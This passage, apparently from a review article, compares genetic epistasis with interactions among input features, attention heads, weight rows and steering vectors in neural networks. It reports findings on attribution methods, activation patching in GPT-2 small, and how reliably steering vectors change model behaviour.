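| Effect of A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of B | 3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Better of Ab and aB | aB | aB | Ab |

Multiplying all effects by a positive number makes the norms of reaction diverge but never cross. The difference between any two genotypes grows by half, and A's share of the combined effect remains two fifths. To transfer the whole set of effects to the second environment, a researcher needs only one extra number, however many variants there are. In the reshuffled case, the genotypes Ab and aB switch rank even though neither allele's effect has changed sign, and the researcher has to estimate every effect again.

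Durvasula and Price measured both kinds of change in *Distinct explanations underlie gene-environment interactions in the UK Biobank* (2025). They paired 33 traits with 10 environmental variables, such as smoking, physical activity and time spent watching television. To detect reshuffled effects, they estimated the genetic correlation between people in different environments, which is 1 if every variant's effect differs between the groups by the same factor. To detect scaling, they tested whether a trait rises more steeply with its polygenic score in one environment than in another. They also compared SNP heritability, the share of trait variance that all measured SNPs explain together, because that share would stay the same if an environment amplified genetic and non-genetic effects equally.

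| Pattern | Evidence | Pairs of trait and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Effects change relative to each other | Genetic correlation below 1 | 19 |
| All genetic effects scale together | Slope of the score and SNP heritability both differ | 28 |
| Genetic and other influences scale together | Slope differs, SNP heritability does not detectably differ | 15 |

Scaling was thus found more often than reshuffling, but it did not explain more variance. In an earlier version of the paper, reshuffling explained an average of 0.30% of the variance of a quantitative trait, and the two kinds of scaling together explained another 0.30%. SNP heritability averaged 29%.

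The genetic correlations that fell significantly below 1 averaged 0.95, as for white blood cell counts in smokers and non-smokers. A correlation can be translated into crossing lines. If genetic values follow a bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen people have the opposite order in the second environment is

arccos(*r*) / π

where *r* is the genetic correlation and the angle is in radians. For *r* = 0.95 this is about 10%, and most of the pairs that trade places would be close together to begin with. For pure scaling, *r* is 1 and the chance is 0.

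Gene-environment interactions seemed much larger for diseases, explaining about 9% of the variance in who was ill. Durvasula and Price attribute this to the scale, because disease is recorded only as present or absent. The environments that seemed to amplify genetic effects on type 2 diabetes did not amplify those on HbA1c, a continuous measure of blood sugar. A shift in average liability is enough to produce this pattern, as in the example of a rare variant and a polygenic background.

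Researchers often analyse sex in the same way as an environment, but they disagree about how it changes genetic effects. Carrie Zhu and colleagues reported in 2023 that it acts mainly by amplifying many effects together. Durvasula and Price found in the earlier version of their paper that reshuffling accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the average quantitative trait and amplification for about 0.2%. The strongest case was waist-to-hip ratio adjusted for body mass index, which had a genetic correlation of 0.66 between men and women. That correlation implies that two randomly chosen genotypes would rank in a different order in men and women about 27% of the time. A score for this trait built from one sex therefore can't be corrected for the other by a single factor.

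Scaling is probably common because many environments do not act directly on individual genes. *Gene-environment interactions*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, suggests that an exposure that modifies one gene's activity should change only that gene's effect. An exposure that acts on a whole pathway should scale the effects of all the variants that work through it, and one that acts further downstream, on something as diffuse as metabolism, should scale both genetic and environmental influences.

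The true shares of variance could be larger than these studies found, because Durvasula and Price tested each environmental variable separately and questionnaires measure most exposures roughly. *A biobank-scale method for learning modulators of gene-environment interaction* (2026) instead learns which combination of many exposures best modifies genetic effects, and it captured on average 1.4 times as much interaction as a single exposure did. Still, Weine and colleagues (2025) observe that gene-environment interactions are the rule in experiments that manipulate the environment, while models that include them have improved the fit to human data in only a few cases. An experimenter can feed flies a diet that no wild fly eats, whereas the environments of volunteers in one country's biobank mostly vary within a much narrower range, which leaves norms of reaction less room to diverge or cross.

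## Interactions among features and components in neural networks

Geneticists can rarely control every gene and every circumstance of an organism, but researchers can change one input or component of a neural network, hold everything else fixed, and run the network again. For any two changes, they can therefore obtain all four values in the interaction coefficient, usually without measurement error. The number of combinations limits this approach, because a network can have hundreds of inputs and hundreds of components.

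### Why scores for single features miss interactions

Researchers often explain a single output of a network by scoring the input features, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are among the most common scores. Researchers remove features, usually by replacing them with a neutral marker, and record the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when researchers restore that feature, taken over every order in which they could restore the features. The values add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

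With only two features, a feature's Shapley value is the mean of its effect when the other feature is absent and its effect when the other is present. The averaged expansion for proteins works the same way, so two features that are both needed for an output of 1 again score 1/2 each. *TT-FSI* (2026) therefore describes Shapley values as fundamentally limited to additive explanations.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a network that classifies film reviews rates as positive. If the researcher removes "never" but keeps "fails", the network rates the sentence as negative, so the positive credit belongs to the two words together. Scores for single words give positive credit to each of them, and someone who read only those scores would conclude that "fails" makes a review more positive.

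Scores for single features can also be identical for inputs that the network processes differently. Suppose that a network's output is 1 if exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise:

| | Feature 2 off | Feature 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 off** | 0 | 1 |
| **Feature 1 on** | 1 | 0 |

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise, so its interaction coefficient is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a network on this function and scored the features with Integrated Gradients. This method moves gradually from a baseline input, here both features off, to the actual input, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. It gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off, even though two effects had cancelled out in the first case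 and there were no effects in the second.

### Scoring pairs of features

Janizek and colleagues' method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. It calculates a score for each feature and then explains that score in terms of the other features. This gives a score for every pair of features and a remaining score for each feature alone, which together still add up to the change in the output.

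The table above fits the formula *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, where each *x* is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. When both are on, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 1/2 and the pair −1, which shows that the interaction cancels the features' individual effects.

Yet −1 is only half of the interaction coefficient. The other half lowers the scores of the single features, so each scores only 1/2 even though it adds 1 when the other is off. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that interactions distort single-feature scores in this way, and finds the same flaw in Shapley values applied to themselves. The Shapley-Taylor index, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a generalization of Shapley values to sets of features, avoids the problem here by giving each feature 1 and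 the pair −2. With more than two features, however, the pairwise version has to assign interactions among larger groups to pairs.

Interaction scores for pairs of features can help explain why two networks disagree. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the other rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In the first network, which was correct, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" is a negative word. The second network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

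The sign of an interaction is still not enough to identify the mechanism. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Two invented outputs show the difference:

| Features present | Either is enough | Feature 2 switches off feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
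| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction coefficient | −1 | −1 |

The four separate values distinguish redundancy from masking, but the coefficient does not.

### Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Exact methods for scoring interactions go through the possible combinations, so in practice they handle at most about 20 features. *TT-FSI* reports that computing one such score, the Faithful Shapley Interaction, requires the model's output for every possible subset of features.

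SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, scales further, to about 1,000 features, by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It treats the network's output as a function of which words the researcher has removed, and again uses the Walsh-Hadamard expansion to write that function as a sum of averaged terms. SPEX combines the outputs of its runs into a limited number of totals, each a sum of some of these terms. If a total contains only one large term, the researcher can identify the words involved by changing which words are missing and observing when the term changes sign. An error-correcting code determines which words to remove, which makes the method tolerant of noise.

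Kang and colleagues judged explanations by how well they predicted the network's output when random sets of words, not used in the fitting, were removed from the text. SPEX improved on scores for single features by up to 20%, but it needs about 20,000 runs of the network for a text with 100 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by fitting a set of decision trees to the network's outputs and reading the interactions off the trees. This worked because large interactions usually came with large terms for smaller groups of the same features. For the largest terms, an average of more than 80% of the terms formed by dropping one feature were also large.

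The comparison between ProxySPEX and an additive model is good evidence that the interactions are real. With more runs, the additive model's predictions stopped improving while those of ProxySPEX kept improving, which suggests that the additive model lacked more than data. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees, so the interactions were few enough to list.

Features can fit the pattern that makes ProxySPEX efficient without having any effect by themselves. If an output needs two words, for example, each word has an averaged single effect of 1/2, even though neither does anything alone. ProxySPEX is more likely to miss an interaction like the −2 in the table, where the averaged single effects are 0, because its decision trees normally choose one feature at a time. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also uses a simpler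 model as a stand-in, to estimate two families of interaction scores. It notes that scores for single features miss the interactions between image patches and words in a network that matches pictures to captions.

### One curve for many DNA letters

Some interactions among input features arise because a single nonlinear curve relates the sum of their effects to the output, as in a protein whose mutations each reduce its stability. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, studied networks that predict the activity of a stretch of DNA from its sequence. They point out that the most widely used attribution methods in genomics assume that the effects of single letters on the prediction add up for sequences similar to the one being explained.

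To test an alternative, they took a DNA sequence, made 100,000 versions with about 10% of the letters changed, and had the network predict the activity of each. They fitted simpler models to the predictions. For one typical sequence, an additive model explained 58% of the variance, and a model that passed the same kind of sum through a curve explained 86%. The curve also improved the fit across 50 different sequences.

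Additivity failed here largely because of saturation. Almost any two changes to a seven-letter protein-binding site reduced the predicted activity nearly to the background level, so further changes could reduce it only slightly. An additive model predicts that each further change will reduce activity as much as it would alone. Much of the failure can therefore be explained without identifying which letters interact, although Seitz and colleagues' software can also fit interactions between specific pairs.

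### What patching one component measures

Researchers also want to know which components inside a network produce its behaviour. Many studies of this question involve transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total, and later components take that total as input. Information can therefore always bypass any particular component on its way to the output.

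Activation patching uses two inputs. On the clean input, *a*, the network shows the behaviour of interest. The corrupted input, *a*′, is a similar text without the feature that produces the behaviour. Let *Y* be a measure of the behaviour and *M*(*a*) the component's activation on the clean input. The researcher can then run the network in four ways:

| | Rest of the network on *a*′ | Rest of the network on *a* |
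|---|---|---|
| **Component's activation from *a*′** | *Y*(*a*′) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) |
| **Component's activation from *a*** | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | *Y*(*a*) |

There are two common ways to measure the component's effect. Denoising inserts its clean activation into the corrupted run, which gives *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′). Noising inserts its corrupted activation into the clean run, which gives *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)). Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising, the usual choice, measures the denoising effect plus an interaction:

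INT = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) + *Y*(*a*′)

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the same double difference as the interaction coefficient in genetics, with the component as one locus and the rest of the network as the other. Denoising and noising measure the same substitution on two different backgrounds, so they agree only if the effect of the substitution does not depend on the background.

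Suppose that the component and the rest of the network each add 1 to the running total on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The size of INT then depends on what later layers do with the total:

| What later layers do | *Y*(*a*′) | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | *Y*(*a*) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass on the total, but never more than 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
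| Pass on only the part above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If later layers cap the total, noising gives an effect of 0 and denoising gives 1. If they pass on only the part above 1, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0. The contributions to the running total are the same in all three cases.

INT is 0 if the component has the same activation on both inputs, or if the rest of the network does. It is also 0 if the effects of changing the component and changing the rest add, as when later layers respond linearly to the total. If the later layers respond smoothly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is at most the product of three quantities: the change in the component's output, the change in the rest of the network's contribution, and the greatest curvature of the later layers' response between the four runs. An interaction should therefore be small when the two inputs are nearly alike.

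### The name-identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given a text such as "Ann and Tom were at work, and Ann handed a letter to", the model should continue with "Tom", the name that has appeared only once.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. It consists of 26 heads. Some help detect that "Ann" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "Ann", and "name movers" copy "Tom" to the output. "Negative name movers" make "Tom" a less likely output.

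For 1,000 pairs of texts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name. The corrupted texts mentioned three different people, so no name occurred twice. Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, had a denoising effect of +2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction with the rest of the network was −2.281, so its noising effect was only +0.294, the 12th largest. When the researchers replaced L9H9's output in the clean run, the rest of the network made up for most of the loss.

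Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had denoising effects near 0. Denoising ranked only one of them in the top 26, while noising ranked all nine in the top 26. These heads' signal affects the answer only if other parts of the network are processing a text with a repeated name, and the corrupted text has none. An analyst who relied on denoising would therefore leave out most of the heads that detect the repetition. Relying on noising instead would underrate the head that contributes most to copying the name.

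Replacing sets of heads produced a stranger result. The table gives the average fall in the score difference when the researchers replaced the activations of the circuit, of the other 118 heads, or of both with activations from the corrupted text:

| | Other heads intact | Other heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit intact** | 0 | 1.44 |
| **Circuit ablated** | 4.75 | 3.68 |

If the 26 circuit heads and the other 118 heads had independent effects, ablating all 144 would lower the difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. It lowered the difference by only 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit heads alone. Ablating all the heads had a smaller effect than ablating the circuit heads alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of texts. The other 118 heads show sign epistasis, because they help the model when the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

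The result also complicates a common test of circuits, the faithfulness test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains. Here that test gives the loss of 1.44. It measures the other heads' effect only while the circuit is intact, so it can't detect that the effect reverses when the circuit is removed.

### Heads that take over from others

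Researchers had already observed that networks can compensate for damage. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name mover heads as a group, they found "backup name movers", heads that contribute more once the main ones are gone. In the same year, McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair in language models the Hydra effect. Self-repair creates the same difficulty as redundant genes in yeast.

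Self-repair can have causes other than redundancy. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described attention heads that suppress a name earlier heads have copied. Removing the earlier heads leaves less for these heads to suppress, which offsets part of the damage.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured both kinds of dependence in GPT-2 small. He ablated the three main name movers together with either the eight backup heads or the two negative name movers. The table gives the change in the score difference between the correct and the repeated name:

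| Groups ablated | Sum of separate changes | Change when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backup heads | −0.813 | −1.869 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | +1.966 | +0.136 |

The backup figures come from one text template and the others are averages over eight conditions, so their sizes are not directly comparable across rows. Losing the backup heads is much more harmful once the main name movers are gone. Removing the negative name movers helps the model greatly while the main name movers are copying the correct name, but hardly at all once the main name movers are gone.

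Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads labeled "backup" behave differently from one another. L10H2 fits the label well, since its noising effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31 when the researchers ablated the main name movers. L11H2 even changed from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three other backup heads had about the same effect with or without the main name movers, although each had a negative interaction with the network as a whole. INT shows that a head has interaction partners but doesn't identify them, just as a difference between two yeast strains doesn't identify the modifier loci. Finding the partners still requires ablating heads in combination.

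### Similar and dissimilar inputs

If interactions were small, denoising and noising would rank a network's heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on several tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted input | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
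| Name identification | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Name identification | Three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Completing a later year | A more different text | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name identification | Three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | A more different text | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

As the theory predicts, the rankings agree best when the two inputs are similar. The two lowest values come from larger models, so the disagreement is not limited to the smallest version of GPT-2. But they are the lowest values Vaidyanathan and colleagues found across several families of models, so they do not show that interactions grow steadily with model size.

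Always choosing similar inputs could reduce the interactions, but it can also hide the effects of some heads. If the corrupted text only swaps the two names, both texts still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition have similar activations on both and patching them does little. Under noising, four of these heads then fall outside the top 26, including one that ranks second when the corrupted text has three different names. Norms of reaction measured over a narrow range of environments have the same limitation.

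Artificial test cases may also make interactions seem rarer than they are. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know what each component does and can check their methods against that knowledge. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs, because Tracr stores each variable separately and later steps read only the variables they need. A method that finds the right components in these networks may therefore fail in a trained network.

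### Rows of weights in two other models

In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found strong interactions in a different kind of component and called them epistasis, the geneticists' term. They studied rows of weights in feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position in a text separately. Each row determines one number in the block's output, and they looked for rows whose output was unusually large. They measured damage using the loss, which is higher when a network predicts its data worse.

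In most of the 22 models the team surveyed, ablating such a row raised the loss more than ablating ordinary rows from the same layer. But they tested one row per model, which couldn't reveal interactions, so they looked at combinations in a few cases.

DNABERT-2 is a transformer trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Ablating one row of its weights raised its loss by 0.0218, and ablating another raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum, which resembles synthetic lethality. Halving the weights in both rows caused a much smaller excess loss, 0.0528. The interaction depends on the strength of the intervention, as it does with mild and severe mutations.

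In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, the team tested three rows from one layer. Ablated alone, row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by 2.2%. The pairs behaved in three different ways:

| Rows ablated | Sum of separate increases | Increase when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% |

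Removing row 749 alone does almost no damage, but removing it along with row 161 nearly eliminates the damage that removing row 161 causes alone. In genetics, this kind of interaction between two mutations is called suppression. A bug that restored the removed weights could produce the same pattern, so the team repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same values. They do not know the mechanism.

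A strong pair is not proof that interactions matter for prediction in general, so the team also fitted models to the effects of ablating various combinations of ten rows in DNABERT-2. They then predicted 20 combinations that they had left out of the fitting. The table gives the share of variance that each model predicted:

| Terms in the model | Weights halved | Rows ablated |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted effect per row | 51.7% | 58.1% |
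| One fitted effect per row and all 45 pairs | 88.8% | 79.0% |

When the weights were halved, adding up the separately measured effects gave worse predictions than using the average. Fitting an effect for each row improved the predictions, because fitted effects can absorb part of an interaction, just as an average effect in a population can. Adding pair terms improved them substantially more, and the model with pairs had the smaller error in all 100 alternative splits of the data. The largest pair term was also for the two rows from the direct experiment.

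When the rows are ablated completely, the remaining variance could come from interactions among three or more rows, or from errors in estimating 45 pair terms. Tzanakakis and colleagues present these cases as proof that such interactions exist in individual models, not as an estimate of how common they are.

### When an additive model is enough

Interactions make an explanation more complicated, so researchers need a way to decide when to include them. Erramilli proposes a procedure he calls mechanistic tomography, after the technique of reconstructing a hidden object from partial views. A researcher changes several components at once, measures the output, and fits an additive model to many such measurements. The researcher then tests whether the model predicts the effects of new interventions of the strength they intend to use. If the errors are proportional, one correction factor may be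 enough. If errors remain, the researcher adds interactions between pairs of components or chooses different components.

Erramilli applied this to the three groups of name-identification heads in GPT-2 small. He ablated 239 different subsets of them and predicted the effect of subsets left out of the fitting:

| Terms in the model | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Separate effect of each group | 75.2% |
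| Plus name movers with backup heads | 77.4% |
| Plus name movers with negative name movers | 88.7% |
| Plus all three pairs of groups | 90.7% |

The additive model couldn't represent that removing negative name movers helps only while the main name movers are working, even though it could give each group of heads a different effect for each number removed.

The backup heads add little to the prediction, even though their interaction with the name movers was large when Erramilli removed both groups completely. Few of the subsets come close to removing both groups, so the interaction contributes little on average. Statistical epistasis likewise contributes little when the interacting gene variants rarely occur together. The shares in the table therefore depend on how Erramilli chose the subsets, deliberately over-representing those with at least two name movers removed.

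Whether an additive model is enough also depends on what the researcher counts as a component. Erramilli used Tracr to build networks that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. If the components include the finished detector, an additive model predicts its value perfectly. If they include only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains about half of the variance, and adding a pairwise term explains the rest. An interaction can thus disappear when a researcher divides the same network into different components, much as magnitude epistasis can disappear on a different scale.

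Nobody knows in advance which parts of a trained network are the right ones to analyze, so additive models need to be tested on the components researchers actually use. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than they could with an additive model. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers.

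Information about pairs of genes does not always improve predictions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Other researchers had hoped to use the attention heads to identify which genes regulate each other. Kendiukhov tested whether the network's scores for pairs of genes help predict which genes respond when an experimenter reduces another gene's activity. Three simple properties of each gene, such as its average activity, gave an accuracy of 0.895, where 0.5 is guessing, and adding the pair scores did not improve it. These scores may fail to capture the true interactions, however, so the result is weak evidence about whether the genes themselves interact.

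Kendiukhov also ablated the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation. Removing as many as 50 of the network's 324 heads did no significant harm, while removing 20 random heads did. He attributes this to redundancy spread across the network. But the 50 heads may not matter for this prediction, and an ablation without an effect is consistent with both explanations, as is a single gene knockout without an effect.

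The clearest success for an additive model comes from Erramilli's test of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. He chose eight layers and added vectors to them in 401 combinations of layers and strengths. Each vector represented the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. He then measured how strongly the model favoured starting its answer with a refusal.

Erramilli's additive model predicted 98.3% of the variance across 128 combinations, on held-out texts and at a strength he had not used for fitting. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised this only from 98.29% to 98.35% and did not reduce the average error, so he stops at the additive model. He doesn't claim that the layers have no interactions, because the data are compatible with pair terms reducing the average error by up to about 6%. The result covers only one set of vectors, one measure of refusal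 and a limited range of strengths.

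## Context-dependent effects of activation steering

Researchers who use activation steering hope that a vector will have the same effect wherever they add it, much as a breeder expects an allele to have the same effect in a new strain. Erramilli's additive model of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B came close to confirming this for a limited range of layers and strengths. In other tests, a vector's effect has depended on the prompt, the model, the vector's strength, and other vectors added at the same time.

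### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

A researcher first needs examples with and without the behaviour of interest. In contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, each example is a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with the answers "Yes" and "No". The network processes the question once with each answer, and the researcher records one layer's activations at the answer's token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word). The steering vector is the average difference:

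*v* = mean of [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

Here *x* is a question, *y*⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, *y*⁻ is the other answer, and *a* stands for the recorded activations. Anything the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out.

To steer the network on a new text, the researcher adds the vector to the running total *h* that passes from layer to layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

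The researcher chooses the layer, the strength *λ* and the token positions. Some researchers add the vector only at the last prompt token, and others add it at every token the network generates. A negative strength should weaken the behaviour.

The success of steering also depends on which activations are used to build the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors from different texts and token positions but added them all in the same way. They tested three models on tasks such as mentioning cats or refusing requests. Vectors that averaged the activations over answers showing the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time.

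### The additive assumption

The vector changes the activations at the chosen layer by the same amount on every input, because the researcher adds the same numbers each time. The assumption is that the behaviour changes by the same amount too. If *m* measures the behaviour and the researcher adds two vectors with strengths *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the assumption is

*m* = *m*₀ + *s*₁*λ*₁ + *s*₂*λ*₂

where *m*₀ is the value without steering and the slopes *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the same for every input. The assumption fails if the slopes differ between prompts, if the response to strength is not a straight line, or if one vector's effect depends on how much of the other is present. In the last case, the two vectors have an interaction coefficient other than 0.

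Adding the same steering vector to a model's residual stream can affect the output differently in different contexts, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the stream's contents. The same is true of changes made by activation patching.

### Prompts on which a vector works backwards

Early reports mostly gave average effects over many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a particular behaviour, in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each prompt, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other answer. The slope should be positive, but on many prompts it was negative, so the vector made the desired answer less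 likely. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were "anti-steerable" in this way.

Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, not on the behaviour. Steering often worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. This bias arose even though A was the desired answer in half of the training examples and B in the other half.

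A steering vector with a positive average effect can still have the opposite effect on some prompts. Suppose that a vector raises the score difference by 3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest. The average effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be 1 − 1 = 0, although the vector's effect on each kind of prompt would be unchanged. Like the average effect of an allele in a population, the average effect of a steering vector depends on how common each context is.

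Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of these failures. They tested steering in Llama-2-7B on 36 datasets, with seven ways of constructing the training prompts. The average effect was positive for every construction, but steering moved about a third of the test samples in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. It includes samples that moved only slightly, so it overstates how often steering does serious harm.

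The main difference between datasets was how well the individual activation differences agreed. This invented example has two datasets, each with three pairs of answers and only two activations:

| | Consistent dataset | Scattered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Difference for pair 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Difference for pair 2 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Difference for pair 3 | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Steering vector (mean) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

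The vector from the consistent dataset resembles all three differences, while the vector from the scattered dataset resembles only the first and points partly against the second. Braun and colleagues found that datasets whose differences agreed more had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. Datasets were also easier to steer when the activations for the two kinds of answers overlapped less. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation between separation and steerability across several families of models. A researcher can therefore get some warning of an unreliable vector before using it.

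Sometimes a vector's effect reverses in a predictable way. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test of a vector built to favour correct answers and added to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. On two sets of questions, the vector favoured the correct answer when the model already gave it more probability, but favoured an incorrect answer when the model gave that one more. One reading is that the vector strengthened whichever answer the model was already inclined to give.

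Steering effects also shrink when the prompt or task changes. Tan and colleagues applied vectors from ordinary prompts to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings, which is a problem for a method meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors built from prompts about style had significantly weaker effects on summaries and emails.

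*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also tested steering models towards acknowledging a cue in the prompt. For one cue, the effect on Gemma-3 12B was +0.26 on one set of questions, +0.10 on another and +0.06 on a third. On the third set, a classifier's accuracy at detecting acknowledgment from the activations did not predict how well steering worked. Information can therefore be easy to detect in a network without being useful for changing its behaviour.

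### The response to strength

Some dependence on strength comes from the scale of measurement. In a choice between two answers, the difference between the model's scores for them is the logarithm of the odds, so it converts into a probability through an S-shaped curve. Suppose that a vector always adds 2 to the difference:

| Score difference without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering | Change |
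|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

A steering vector can have the same effect on an underlying scale for three prompts but three different effects on the measured scale. This resembles global epistasis, in which a nonlinear curve relates the two scales. A monotonic curve can't account for anti-steerable prompts, where the vector shifts behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended, because it preserves the direction of an effect. These prompts resemble sign epistasis, in which a mutation is beneficial in some genetic backgrounds and harmful in others.

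This conversion does not explain every departure from a straight line. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the score difference on almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this failure mathematically in a simplified model, where beyond a certain strength the probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt. It recommends finding that limit first, then choosing the strength below it that expresses the behaviour most strongly without reducing quality too much.

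A nonlinear response also makes it harder to apply a result from one use of a model to another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares steering in chat with steering in agents, which are models that carry out tasks. Its fitted curves rule out an effect proportional to steering strength. The ratio between the effects in the two settings therefore varies with strength, so no single factor converts one effect to the other at every strength.

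The response can still be nearly linear over a narrow range. Steering towards acknowledging cues had a fairly stable effect at the strengths tested, and Erramilli's additive model of refusals held within its tested range. These results don't conflict with the others, since a curve can look straight over a short stretch. Researchers can use an additive model within the tested range but shouldn't expect it to hold at much higher strengths.

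### Adding two vectors at once

People who deploy a model may want it to answer briefly and in German. If steering vectors combined additively, they could build one vector for each property and add both. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this works. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that the reported failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths.

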